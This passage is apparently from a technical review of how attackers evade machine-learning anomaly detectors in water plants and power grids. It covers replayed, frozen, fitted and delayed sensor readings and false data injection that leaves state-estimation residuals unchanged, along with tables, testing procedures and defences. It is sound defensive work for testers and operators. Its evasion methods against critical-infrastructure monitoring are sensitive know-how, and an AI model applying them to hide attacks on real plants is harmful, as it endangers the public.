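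In two of the five studies, the attacker needs recordings of the plant under attack to train a substitute for the detector. One is the power-system study *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020). To collect those recordings, the attacker would have to attack the plant, which would set off the alarm they are trying to avoid.

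The other three attacks, including the one by Zizzo and colleagues, have a timing problem. Many detectors judge each reading against the ones just before it. To make a bad reading at noon look normal, the attacker may have to start altering readings at 11:50, which requires knowing what the noon reading will be. According to the review, an attacker will seldom know precisely how a plant behaves under attack. The alternative is to change the earlier readings afterwards in the historian, where the new values may contradict other records.

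The review found no particular obstacle to the remaining four approaches. One is replay, and the other three are earlier work led by Erba, so an outside assessment would be more convincing. Two of these three include white-box attacks. The review assumes the attacker knows the detector, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider that knowledge very hard to get.

The reviewers then emulated the BATADAL water network, with controllers exchanging real industrial protocol messages, and ran 25 concealed attacks against one autoencoder detector. When the attacker replayed whole network packets for several signals at once, a software library raised an error, and some signals froze at an old value while others replayed as planned.

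The failed replay sometimes hid the attack better than a clean one. In one attack that made a tank overflow, the detector's recall was 0.25 with no concealment, 0.32 when the attacker replayed the values cleanly, and 0.05 when the replay went wrong and left some readings frozen. Real controllers may not produce the same error, and the detector missed most of this attack even without concealment.

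Given the review, plant operators can worry less about attacks that depend on a precise forecast of the plant, unless someone outside the control room, such as a contractor, has a good simulation of it. Replay remains a concern, as does an attack that learns from overheard normal readings, and neither requires knowing the detector's settings. In 2020 Erba and colleagues showed on the WADI test bed that they could compute false readings in about five milliseconds, much less than the plant's logging interval, although they simulated the tampering instead of sending the readings over the network.

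### Six studies side by side

| Study | Goal | What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows | Sees the detector's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019 | Hide an attack and keep its physical effect | Sensor readings sent to the controller | Everything about the detector | Can compute them |
| Zizzo and colleagues, 2019 | Hide an attack | Reported readings, 2.87 of 12 sensors on average | Everything about the detector, and how the plant will develop | Can compute them |
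| Erba and colleagues, 2020 | Hide an attack | Readings between controllers and supervisory computer: all, a chosen few, or one controller's | White-box: everything about the detector. Black-box: normal readings, and that it uses deep learning | White-box: can compute them. Black-box: no |
| Anthi and colleagues, 2020 | Make attack data look harmless | Values in a recorded power-system data set | All the training data and features, but not the model | No, uses a substitute model |
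| Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 | Hide an attack, or cause alert fatigue | Sensor readings sent to the controller, never actuator states | Data similar to the training data, but not the model | Yes |
| Blakely, 2026 | Disturb the process, without regard to the detector | Sensor readings and actuator commands in recorded data | Four levels of knowledge about the plant | No |

Anthi and colleagues attacked detectors trained on labelled examples of attacks, so those detectors were not anomaly detectors in the sense used here. Their study is the only one of the six that uses power-system data.

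### A threat statement for an invented water utility

Suppose a town's water utility has six pumping stations, each with its own controller, and a detector in the control room that reads 60 signals once a minute. All the details are invented. Its threat statement might read:

The utility tests whether an intruder can drain the north reservoir from 5 metres to 2 metres, where the hospital loses pressure, before the detector raises an alarm. The pumps can lower the level by half a metre an hour, so this takes six hours. A crew needs an hour to reach the station, so an alarm after the fifth hour counts as a miss. The intruder has taken over the north station's controller and can run its pumps. They can read and alter the nine signals it reports to the control room, but not the other 51. They have listened to the station's reports for four weeks and know what kind of detector the utility uses,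 but they don't know its threshold and cannot see its alarms. In a second run, the intruder can read all 60 signals and has a copy of the detector to practise on, but can still alter only nine. The utility does not test an intruder who can alter all 60, because no threshold would catch one. A float switch in the reservoir covers that case by telephoning the duty engineer on a separate line.

The utility chose the north station because only one meter outside it responds to the reservoir's level. That meter measures flow in the main downstream and reports through another station. A station with many related measurements elsewhere would have been an easier test for the detector. If the flow meter fails or is removed for repair, the result no longer applies and the utility should rerun the test without it.

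## Testing a detector with falsified sensor readings

Once the threat statement is settled, the tester takes a recorded attack and, for its full duration, overwrites only the readings that the attacker described in the statement could alter. The tester then runs the detector again, and the drop in recall measures how much that attacker could hide.

Recall seldom falls to zero, because a detector that wrongly flags some normal readings will also flag some well-disguised ones. If 9% of normal readings set off the alarm, a recall of 9% on disguised attacks means that the detector can no longer tell disguised attacks from normal readings. The false-alarm rate is therefore the baseline for judging the new recall.

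Testing should start with crude falsifications. An attacker can freeze a reading at its usual value after monitoring network traffic for a while, but tailoring every reading to evade the detector may require knowing its model and threshold. If a crude falsification works, an intruder has no reason to try anything harder, and the tester can postpone the harder tests until the gap is fixed.

### What makes a false reading inconsistent

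Engineers often describe a plant with two equations, one for how its state changes and one for what the sensors report:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + D·u(k)

Here x(k) is the true state at step k, such as the water levels, u(k) holds the commands to the pumps and valves, and y(k) holds the sensor readings. A, B, C and D are tables of fixed numbers that describe the plant. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Alessandro Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer use these equations to separate three kinds of consistency that a detector could check.

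Consistency between sensors comes from the matrices C and D, which relate all the readings at one moment to the same state. If the outlet pump is running and the tank is draining, for example, the flow meter behind the pump can't read zero. Consistency over time comes from the matrices A and B, which limit how far the state can move in one step, so a tank can't lose half its water in a second. Statistical consistency means that each signal keeps its usual average and spread, and the small jitter that the instrument adds.

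Crude falsifications break these in different ways.

| Falsification | Between sensors | Over time | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading frozen at its average | Usually broken | Nothing jumps, but nothing moves either | Average kept, spread lost |
| Random values with the usual average and spread | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Replay of every signal | Kept | Broken only where the replay starts and ends | Kept |
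| Replay of some signals | Often broken | Broken only where the replay starts and ends | Kept |

None of these falsifications requires knowledge of the plant's physics or the detector's settings. A person looking at a trend chart would notice a level that has been perfectly flat for an hour, and a detector should flag it too.

### Four published detectors, three failures

Erba and Tippenhauer tried these falsifications on four detectors from leading security conferences, none of which is a deep neural network. The table gives each detector's recall before and after falsification, with the attacker controlling every signal the detector reads.

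| Detector | What it reads | Unaltered | Frozen | Random | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on one signal (PASAD) | One tank level in SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules mined from normal data | All 43 signals in BATADAL | 0.47 | below 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction from a signal's own past, with a CUSUM test | One pressure in BATADAL | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | below 0.01 |
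| Support vector machine | Three water levels in a SWaT simulation, each at two times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

PASAD learns what normal stretches of a signal look like and measures how far a new stretch lies from the middle of that group. A signal frozen at its average lies close to the middle, and in the tests, so did random values around that average. PASAD's recall of 0.06 or 0.07 was no higher than its false-alarm rate of 7% to 11%, so it effectively failed to detect the falsified readings, having learned which values are common but very little about how a tank behaves.

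The mined rules have roughly the form "when this happens, that must also be true". When every signal is frozen, nothing happens that would make a rule apply, so the detector raises no alarm. Random values triggered alarms, mainly because pumps and valves appeared to switch at random. But when the falsified data put pumps and valves in nonexistent states, recall fell to 0.05 because no rule covered those states. A tester can check for this weakness without machine learning by seeing what the detector does with data that no rule covers.

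Although this detector reads all 43 signals, it also appears surprisingly poor at checking them against one another. Replaying or freezing only four signals, spread over at most three of the network's nine controllers, reduced recall from 0.47 to about 0.01. With two signals, recall was still 0.44.

The third detector is a version of the one Urbina and colleagues proposed, which keeps a running total to catch small deviations that persist. It predicts each reading from the previous ones. After a short run of identical readings, it predicts the same value again, so the residual shrinks to almost nothing and the running total has almost nothing to accumulate. The advantage of a stateful test therefore depends on the source of the expected value. Recall was already low before any falsification, at 0.28, partly because the detector monitored only one pressure signal, although that signal alone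 revealed more attacks (8 of 14) than any other.

The fourth detector held against everything except a full replay. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, and this one judged three water levels together, each read now and again 100 steps later. Erba and Tippenhauer wanted to know why it held, so they took parts away and retrained it:

- Without the later readings, it still caught levels frozen at their mean but missed all those frozen at their median.
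- With only one level at two times, every falsification brought recall to zero.
- With all six values but only normal training data, it was as robust as before.

The detector's strength therefore came from checking the levels jointly and over time, not from having seen examples of attacks. The weakened versions did as well as the full one on unaltered attacks, each with a recall of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3%, so they would all have passed a standard evaluation.

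Two of the study's four detectors, the mined rules and the CUSUM version, are reconstructions from published descriptions. The rebuilt rule miner did not reproduce its original results on SWaT and WADI, so the test used BATADAL instead. For PASAD, the researchers had to read the threshold off a published graph. The one detector that held up watched only three simulated levels and started from a near-perfect score, so nobody knows whether it would hold up on a real plant with a hundred signals. The findings of failure seem more reliable than the finding of success, because each failure has a plain explanation.

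Some attacks on the tank level PASAD monitored stayed partly visible, probably because the falsification stopped when the recorded attack ended, while the tank was still away from its normal state. A real intruder could keep falsifying readings until the level recovered, so a test that stops at the labelled end of the attack overstates the detector's performance.

### Replaying part of the plant

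Full replay is a hard test but not very informative, because every reading in it was once normal. Most intruders could replay only some signals, and the results then depend on the data set and on which signals are replayed.

Erba and colleagues replayed parts of the BATADAL and WADI datasets to an autoencoder-based detector. On BATADAL, replaying anywhere from 2 to 35 hand-picked signals out of 43 raised more alarms than leaving the attack undisguised. Recall rose from 0.60 to as much as 0.94, with 25 signals replayed. Replaying 40 signals lowered recall, as did replaying all the signals of a single controller, which reduced it to 0.36. That controller's signals mostly describe one station, so they are probably consistent with each other and have little to do with the rest.

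On WADI, partial replay raised more alarms only when it covered between 15 and 60 of the 82 signals. Replaying ten or fewer signals lowered recall slightly, from 0.68 to between 0.60 and 0.65, except that replaying four lowered it to 0.44. Recall was 0.64 when the replay covered one controller's signals. The paper's general claim that replay backfires when it covers less than 95% of the signals is too broad, because it describes results for hand-picked signals on BATADAL.

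Whether partial replay is detected also depends on the detector. The same kind of partial replay, using four signals on the same simulated network, evaded the mined rules. A utility can't rely on its own detector to catch partial replay without testing it with signals from its own controllers.

### True values at the wrong time

An attacker can also leave every value intact and change only the messages' arrival times. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* tested this against detectors that monitor network traffic. These detectors sort messages into fixed time slots and compute counts, sizes and gaps for each slot. A message that arrives slightly early or late can land in the neighbouring slot, which changes the figures for both slots even though the content is the same. The attacker needs to control the timing of their own traffic and never queries the detector.

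The researchers tested timing shifts on two public data sets, with fourteen kinds of attack traffic and three classifiers. For slow denial-of-service traffic in one data set, between 79% and 96% of the slots that the classifiers had caught now passed as normal. For denial of service, scanning and password guessing in the other, fewer than 1.5% did. Timing shifts only help when an attack spreads over several slots and has messages near the slot boundaries. Some of the measured success comes from the way slots are counted, since a slot with no messages left produces no record to flag.

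Larger timing shifts hid more attacks but were easier to notice. The researchers report in full how often checks missed the shifts for only one kind of attack. In that attack, a check that compared expected with actual arrival times missed 92% of the traffic with the smallest shifts and 34% with the largest. Checks based on each connection's own past variation missed more than 91% at every shift size, partly because the attack is designed to stay within that variation.

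These were classifiers trained on labelled attacks, not models of normal process data, so the percentages don't apply to a tank-level detector, though the idea may. If a flow reading reaches the detector a minute after the matching level reading, a check between the two sensors would compare readings from different moments. The study leaves shifts between several sensors to later work. For now, a tester can at least find out whether the detector uses the time a reading was taken or the time it arrived.

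### Readings fitted to the detector

Frozen and replayed readings ignore what the detector expects. A better-informed attacker starts from it. For a detector that averages the squared gaps over n signals, the attacker looks for changes δ that satisfy

(1/n) · Σ (x(i) + δ(i) − x̂(i))² ≤ τ, with δ(i) ≠ 0 for at most k signals

where x(i) is the true reading of signal i, x̂(i) is the value the detector expects after seeing the falsified data, τ is the threshold and k is the number of signals the attacker can alter. In words: keep the residual below the threshold while changing few sensors.

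Invented numbers show why few can be enough. Suppose a plant has 82 signals, with an ordinary gap of 0.05 on each, and an attack on the pumps pushes five of them 0.4 away from their expected values. The average squared gap rises from 0.0025 to 0.0121. With a threshold of 0.005, the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker makes four of the five look ordinary, the average drops to 0.0044 and the alarm stops, although the fifth signal is still eight times further off than usual. A detector that used the largest gap would still catch it. (The sketch leaves out one complication, which is that altering one reading also changes what the detector expects of the others.)

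Erba and colleagues tested a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker. The black-box attacker learned how to make abnormal readings look normal by eavesdropping on normal ones. The table shows the detector's recall after each attack, with a replay attack for comparison.

| Signals altered | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI (0.68 unaltered): all 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
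| WADI: 4 hand-picked | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| WADI: one controller's | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| BATADAL (0.60 unaltered): all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL: one controller's | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The best-known result, a fall from 0.68 to 0.12 with 4 of 82 sensors, is for a white-box attacker and sensors chosen with hindsight. The researchers picked the ones that earlier unrestricted attacks had altered most often. The single-controller results are better evidence for a real plant because the sensors were not chosen to suit the attacker. On WADI, the figure for these attacks is also 0.12.

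Knowing the detector's settings helps an attacker much more in some cases than in others. On BATADAL, it made no difference in the two rows above. On WADI, it cut the remaining recall by two thirds in the one-controller case. A utility therefore can't assume that keeping the threshold secret will protect it, or that secrecy won't help.

The detector compared the readings only with one another and with what it had learned, and fitted falsified readings largely agree with both. When the attacker could alter only some signals, the others could still disagree, but on WADI each of them counted for only 1/82 of the total.

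The black-box attacker doesn't need much data. On BATADAL, an attacker with a quarter of the year's normal readings hid attacks almost as well as one with the full year, and the detector's recall was 0.16 instead of 0.14. On WADI, a tenth of the two weeks of readings gave a recall of 0.24, which is better for the attacker than the 0.31 from all of them. The paper reports both 0.24 and 0.50 for a twentieth of the readings, so that result is unreliable. The samples were drawn at random from the whole recording, and an intruder who listened for a day and a half in one stretch would see less variety.

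An attacker who could read and alter only one controller's signals still lowered recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. This is the weakest attacker in the study, and the closest to someone who has broken into only one pumping station.

### Does a different model help?

Erba and colleagues found that the same black-box readings, unchanged, also reduced the recall of two other detector designs on BATADAL. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier readings, and the other was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns along the series. With all 43 signals altered, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network. With four signals altered, it fell to 0.38 and 0.50 respectively, compared with 0.49 for the original autoencoder.

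In both cases, changing the type of neural network helped the defender little, and the LSTM was if anything easier to fool than the autoencoder. This result is limited because all three detectors learn from the same normal data and add up their errors in the same way, and because the researchers rebuilt the LSTM and convolutional versions from published descriptions. Erba and Tippenhauer left fitted readings out of their study, so the support vector machine that withstood frozen levels has not been tested against this harder attack.

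*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reports that Zizzo and colleagues' average for SWaT, 2.87 of 12 sensors, also came from an LSTM. That is about a quarter of the sensors, against 5% for WADI, but the figures can't be used to rank the test beds because they describe different detectors, plants and definitions of success. A tester should also report the number of sensors for each attack separately, because a utility will want to know which attacks, if any, need only one, and an average doesn't show that.

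### The live test

Most of these results come from recordings, but Erba and colleagues also ran the detector on the real WADI test bed. They collected 15 hours of normal readings from 62 sensors, then let the plant run undisturbed for seven hours. The detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, covering nearly 5% of that time.

They then manipulated the actuators to repeat five of WADI's recorded anomalies, for between one and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none with either white-box or black-box concealment. The attacker controlled every sensor, which is the more favourable case for an attack, and the researchers only simulated the tampering. Five short anomalies are also a very small sample. The test does show that readings could be falsified as the plant ran, when nobody could compute them in advance.

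### Detectors with plant rules beside them

Real plants rarely depend on a learned detector alone. Many also have rule checkers, which compare sensor and actuator states with relationships that engineers have defined. A rule might require a tank's inlet valve to be open within a few seconds of the tank running low.

*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a recurrent neural detector and a rule checker together on SWaT and WADI. The attacker knew everything about the neural detector but could learn from the rule checker only whether a set of readings passed. Readings fitted to the neural detector alone often broke the rules, so the rules added protection. When the attacker also adjusted the reported actuator states until the rules accepted them, both defences failed. The neural detector's accuracy fell by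 about 50% on average.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the attack concealed, because it falls equally when a detector misses an attack and when it flags normal data. Jia and colleagues altered both attack data and normal data, so a tester needs recall and the false-alarm rate separately. The results include many false alarms, which would help an attacker who wants operators to ignore the detector but expose one who wants to stay hidden. Jia and colleagues also used labelled attacks to set the detector's thresholds. A utility without such records couldn't do this, so their detector probably performed better before the attack than one in service would.

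### Attack policies learned by practice

More recent work uses reinforcement learning to find attacks. A program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, trained a policy to delay control messages on a test bed that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. The score rewarded valve wear and errors in the mixture, and penalised detection. The attacker already had to be able to delay messages between the controller and the field devices.

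The researchers trained five neural detectors of different designs. Against randomly timed delays, recall was between 0.84 and 0.99. The learned policy changed this, and the more it knew, the greater the change:

| What the attacker knew about the detector | Recall of the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 0.70 |
| Some features or settings (patient policy) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Everything | Below 0.003 |

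The 0.70 figure overstates how well the detectors performed. Precision also fell to about 0.51, from at least 0.82, so nearly half of what they flagged was normal. When the attacker had partial knowledge, a bolder policy that aimed for quick disruption worked less well than a patient one, leaving recall near 0.60 for four of the five detectors.

On validation runs, the chosen policy cut throughput by about 4% and raised the number of operating cycles by about 8%. Such an attack wears out valves early and makes some batches slightly wrong without causing an overflow. A maintenance team might attribute both problems to age.

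Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work in blending, dosing and filtration, where the timing has enough slack to hide small delays. They don't expect it to work in fast motion control and safety loops, where a delay of a few milliseconds may visibly break the process. The study covers only neural detectors, so it leaves open whether a written rule on valve timing would catch the delays. The researchers trained the attack policy in a simulation against detectors they had built, then tested it against different ones on the test bed. An attacker who "knows nothing" in this study has therefore had a good deal of practice on detectors of the same general kind.

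### When the test reuses the attacks

Falsified samples are now easy to produce in bulk. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) generated 112,480 samples by altering SWaT's recorded attack data, added them to 410,400 normal readings, and trained three classifiers on the mixture. They report 95% accuracy on attack data that the classifiers had not trained on.

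That data is 88% normal, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would score 88%. One of the three, a random forest, did this and missed all 53,900 attack readings. The best found 34,060, or 63%, with no false alarms, which is respectable but much weaker than a score of 95% suggests. The paper's precision and recall don't reveal the problem because they measure how well the classifiers identify normal readings, which gives the random forest a recall of 1.0.

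The samples came from the same 36 attacks used for testing, so a classifier that recognises slightly altered copies of those attacks may not detect a new one. Mustafa and colleagues describe a drop in detection when detectors are tested on their samples, but the published results don't include that comparison, only the scores of classifiers trained on the samples. A utility that buys or builds a set of falsified samples should ask which attacks they came from and keep some attacks out of the set for the final test.

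### What each outcome tells the tester

A fall in recall is only the start of a diagnosis. Which falsification caused it, and which did not, narrows down the missing check.

| Outcome | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings bring recall down to the false-alarm rate | The detector judges signals one at a time, or falls silent when nothing changes | Freeze one controller's signals only, to see how little it takes |
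| Random readings raise more alarms | The detector notices jumps; this is no evidence that it compares sensors | Repeat with frozen readings |
| Replaying one controller's signals raises more alarms | A signal from another controller contradicts them | Find that signal and repeat the test without it |
| Replaying one controller's signals lowers recall | Nothing outside that controller weighs enough to contradict them | Look for a related measurement elsewhere |
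| Replaying every signal hides the attack | Expected, since every reading was once normal | Check what the plant measures outside the attacker's reach |
| Black-box readings hide as much as white-box ones | The detector's secrets protect little | Check who can record normal data |
| Accuracy falls but recall does not | The falsified data causes false alarms | Test again for alert fatigue |

A passed test is harder to interpret than a failed one. If a detector catches frozen, random and partly replayed readings, the tester has ruled out the simple attacks on the tested signals under the test's threat statement. Fitted or delayed readings may still get through.

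The invented utility from the previous section shows how a tester might use this. The intruder is draining the north reservoir and can alter the nine signals, out of 60, that come from its station. Suppose the detector, which averages squared gaps, raises an alarm after 40 minutes if the nine signals are left alone, after an hour if they are frozen, and after two hours if they are replayed. If they are replaced with black-box readings fitted from four weeks of listening, it raises no alarm in all six hours.

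The downstream flow meter, which the intruder can't alter, showed the drain the whole time. The detector reads this meter every minute, but it averages squared residuals (the gaps between actual and expected readings) over 60 signals, which can hide one large residual. Suppose the meter's residual was 0.4 and the other 59 signals had their usual residual of 0.05. The average would be 0.0051, below the 0.006 threshold, and the detector would raise no alarm. Before anyone replaces the detector, the tester should rerun the same six hours with the meter's residual scored separately.

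## Finding the measurements a power grid must protect

Power grid operators are better placed than the invented water utility because they have equations that relate their meters' readings to one another. An engineer can use these equations to work out which meters an attacker would need to tamper with to stay hidden, and which ones to protect.

### Estimating the state of the grid

A bus is a point in the grid where lines, generators or customers connect. Engineers describe the timing of the alternating voltage at each bus as a voltage angle, and the power on a line depends mainly on the difference between the angles at its two ends. Most meters measure the power on a line, or the power entering or leaving the grid at a bus, rather than these angles.

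State estimation is the calculation that finds the angles from the power readings. Its simplest form uses a linear approximation called the DC model:

z = Hx + e

Here z contains the meter readings, x the angles (the state), and e the meter errors. H is a constant matrix determined by the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more meters than unknown angles, so no set of angles fits every reading exactly. The estimator computes the best fit, x̂, giving more weight to more precise meters.

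The spare readings let the software check for bad data. Here the expected readings are Hx̂, so the residual is z − Hx̂, and the software raises an alarm when the residual's overall size exceeds the threshold. It can then drop the reading with the largest residual, estimate again, and repeat until the check passes. This works well against a broken meter, whose readings are usually inconsistent with those of nearby meters.

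### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that the same check doesn't stop deliberate tampering, although engineers had long assumed it would. Two meters that measure the same quantity show why. If they are weighted equally, the estimate is the average of their readings.

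| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Size of each residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 added to both | 11.0 | 11.1 | 11.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 added to A only | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.55 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the estimate is wrong by 1, but the residual hasn't changed. The check can measure only the difference between the two meters' readings, which is still 0.1.

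The general case works the same way. Let c be the error the attacker wants in the estimated state, and let the false addition be Hc. The estimator then returns x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The falsified readings are exactly what the meters would have reported if the grid had been in state x + c. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold that accepts the true readings also accepts the false ones.

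If the utility protects meter B, for instance by authenticating its readings, the attacker can alter only A. The third row shows this case, in which the residual is nine times larger. Protection limits false readings but doesn't rule them out. With a threshold of 0.2, meter A could still read 0.5 too high undetected, and the estimate would be off by 0.25.

### How many protected meters are enough

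*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba et al., 2010) showed that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks across a whole grid. Such a set contains the fewest meters the estimator needs to find every angle.

If the protected meters determine every angle, any false state would require a change in at least one of their readings, which the attacker can't make. If they leave some combination of angles undetermined, the attacker can shift the estimate of that combination without changing any protected reading.

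The protected set therefore needs as many meters as there are unknown angles. One bus serves as the reference for the rest, so the 300-bus test grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter used needs 299 of its 1,122 meters protected. Their 118-bus grid needs 117 of 490. This is only about a quarter of the meters, but protecting them still means visiting many substations.

Each of the 299 protected meters must add independent information. The DC model ignores losses, so meters at the two ends of a line carry the same information and count as one. The choice of meters also depends on the measurement matrix H, which changes when a line goes out of service, so the operator has to recheck the set after lasting changes to the network.

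Protecting only part of the set still helps. If a utility protects 250 independent meters on the 300-bus grid, the attacker can choose among 49 independent kinds of error instead of 299. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast method for choosing which measurements to protect when checking every combination would take too long. It also covers where to place secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly against a shared clock. Bobba and colleagues also found that independent checks on selected angles help.

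### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs to know H and to alter the right readings, either by tampering with the meters or by changing the readings on their way to the control centre. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that neither is easy. Utilities guard the network's configuration, although commercial maps, satellite photographs and careless staff may reveal parts of it.

The number of meters an attacker must compromise depends heavily on which ones they are. With meters picked at random, an attacker needed roughly 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. But 10 well-chosen meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one voltage angle on the 300-bus grid, and 4 were enough at the weakest point of each test grid. Averages over random meters are therefore misleading for defence. The operator also has the measurement matrix H, and can use it to find the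 weak points first.

In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the network a simulated attacker knew. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large changes that didn't fit together.

The attack does not depend on the linear approximation either. Control centres can use the fuller, non-linear AC model, whose check tends to catch false data designed for the linear model unless the attacker knows at least half of the network. But with complete knowledge of the network, Hoque and colleagues' attacker moved one angle on a 14-bus grid by 4 degrees without raising an alarm, and did the same on a 118-bus grid.

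### Detectors that learn what grid readings look like

Adding a vector of the form Hc to the measurements leaves the residual unchanged, but the resulting state estimate may still be unusual for the time of day or the load. From 2016 onwards, researchers trained models to detect this from the readings, first support vector machines and later several kinds of neural network. Most of these models are classifiers trained on labelled examples of false data.

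Machine learning detectors do well until the attacker takes them into account. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, trained a neural network on 30,000 simulated sets of readings from a 118-bus grid, half of them falsified. Its recall on ordinary false data was 98.6%. The researchers then let an attacker who knew the grid and the detector adjust the false data to fool both the residual check and the neural network. Recall fell to between 0.9% and 18.9%, depending on the setting. This is a strong attacker, controlling at least 75 of the 186 meters.

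Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds such altered samples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Recall rose to between 5.9% and 69.3%. Training took 650 seconds instead of 10. A utility could easily spare that time, although Li and colleagues consider it a drawback. A bigger problem is that the defence barely worked when the attacker controlled 75 meters, the smallest number tested.

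Attacks did less damage in tests on laboratory data. Anthi and colleagues used 78,377 data points from a small power test bed, with relay logs and synchronised measurements instead of state estimates. Altered inputs lowered the F1 scores of their two best classifiers by 16 and 20 percentage points, from 0.93 and 0.87, and adversarial training recovered part of the loss.

Those starting scores may be too high because the data were split at random into training and test sets, which can put nearly identical neighbouring readings from a time series in both. On another power data set, Hoque and colleagues measured an average F1 across attack types of 0.96 with shuffled data and 0.80 when they trained on the earlier part of each recording and tested on the rest.

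Monitoring network traffic is no substitute for protecting the measurements. On real control traffic from substations, the same group's detector caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a value, because it read only the message headers and not the values inside. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift.

### New defences in 2026

*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) makes the detector's input unpredictable by adding random values to each set of readings before it reaches the neural network. It draws these values from the usual range of the less important readings. False data that an attacker has tuned to the original input then no longer matches what the network receives. The study used 40,000 simulated samples and tested each detector on 1,000 altered ones.

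| Grid | No defence | Adversarial training | Padding with zeros | Padding with realistic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 35.1% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| 30 buses | 30.4% | 58.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| 118 buses | 39.7% | 60.1% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| 300 buses | 40.0% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 96.1% |

The figures are the share of altered samples detected. Padding looks far better than adversarial training, but the new kind of padding beats padding with zeros on only two of the four grids, and by about one percentage point. A more serious problem is that the attacker in this test knows the model and its training data but not the padding. An attacker who knew about the padding could look for changes that survive many random versions of it, and Riya and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers to later work. They report no false-alarm rate. Their reference list also contains placeholder authors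 such as "Scholar, E. and Expert, F.", which is reason enough to wait for an independent replication.

A second defence exploits a flaw in attacks generated by neural networks. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studies attackers who have no model of the grid. They train a neural network on old readings to generate plausible new ones, which they send in place of the real data. On simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses, using real load records from Texas, the standard residual check flagged 1% to 5% of these attacks, no more than its false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained on attacks that add Hc to the real readings had F1 scores of at least 0.96 on those attacks, but between 0.00 and 0.69 on the generated data.

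The generated readings agreed with each other too closely. Real meters have random errors that no model can predict, so a network trained to reproduce readings as closely as possible tends to smooth the errors away. In the two-meter example, it might output 11.05 for both, with a residual of zero, when real meters differ by about 0.1. The median residual score of the generated data was 4 to 44 times smaller than normal.

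The fix is to raise an alarm when the residual is unusually small as well as when it is unusually large. This check caught 89% to 99% of the generated attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of normal snapshots, and it needs no examples of attacks. Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the meters' errors were correlated or didn't follow the usual bell curve, as may well happen on a real grid.

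The test can't detect an attack that adds a vector of the form Hc to the measurements, because the real meters' errors remain. Liu, Wu and Liu didn't test an attacker who adds realistic noise back in, though that seems the obvious next move.

### Slow changes to the estimated state

To detect false data that doesn't change the residual, Hoque and colleagues monitored the estimated state. They compared two tests, both calibrated on normal data. One forecasts an angle from its recent trend and adds up the errors. The other learns how the angles normally move together as demand changes, and measures how far a new estimate departs from that pattern. The attacker, who knows the full AC model, introduces a false angle gradually. The table gives the share of 50 attacks that each test caught.

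| False change per step | 14 buses: trend | 14 buses: pattern | 118 buses: trend | 118 buses: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The trend test fails because its forecast is built on recent estimates, so the forecast follows a slowly growing error. The pattern test depends on the size of the accumulated error, which became detectable on the 14-bus grid once the false angle reached about 0.36 degrees. On the 118-bus grid, the pattern test missed half of the slowest attacks, but it raised false alarms in only 1.1% of normal runs, compared with 6.7% for the trend test.

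These loads were synthetic. Real demand changes with the seasons and with new solar farms, which would widen the normal pattern and let an attacker make larger changes without detection. An attacker who coordinates false changes across many buses could also stay closer to the pattern than one who targets a single angle.

A learned detector that read the measurements directly did worse under attack. On the linear 14-bus model with some lines unmetered, false data designed to evade it cut its recall to 0.26, and training on such data raised it only to 0.53. An operator who can't yet protect a full set of basic measurements would do better to list the errors that are still possible with the protected meters in place, introduce each one slowly in a simulation, and record how large it grows before any test raises an alarm.

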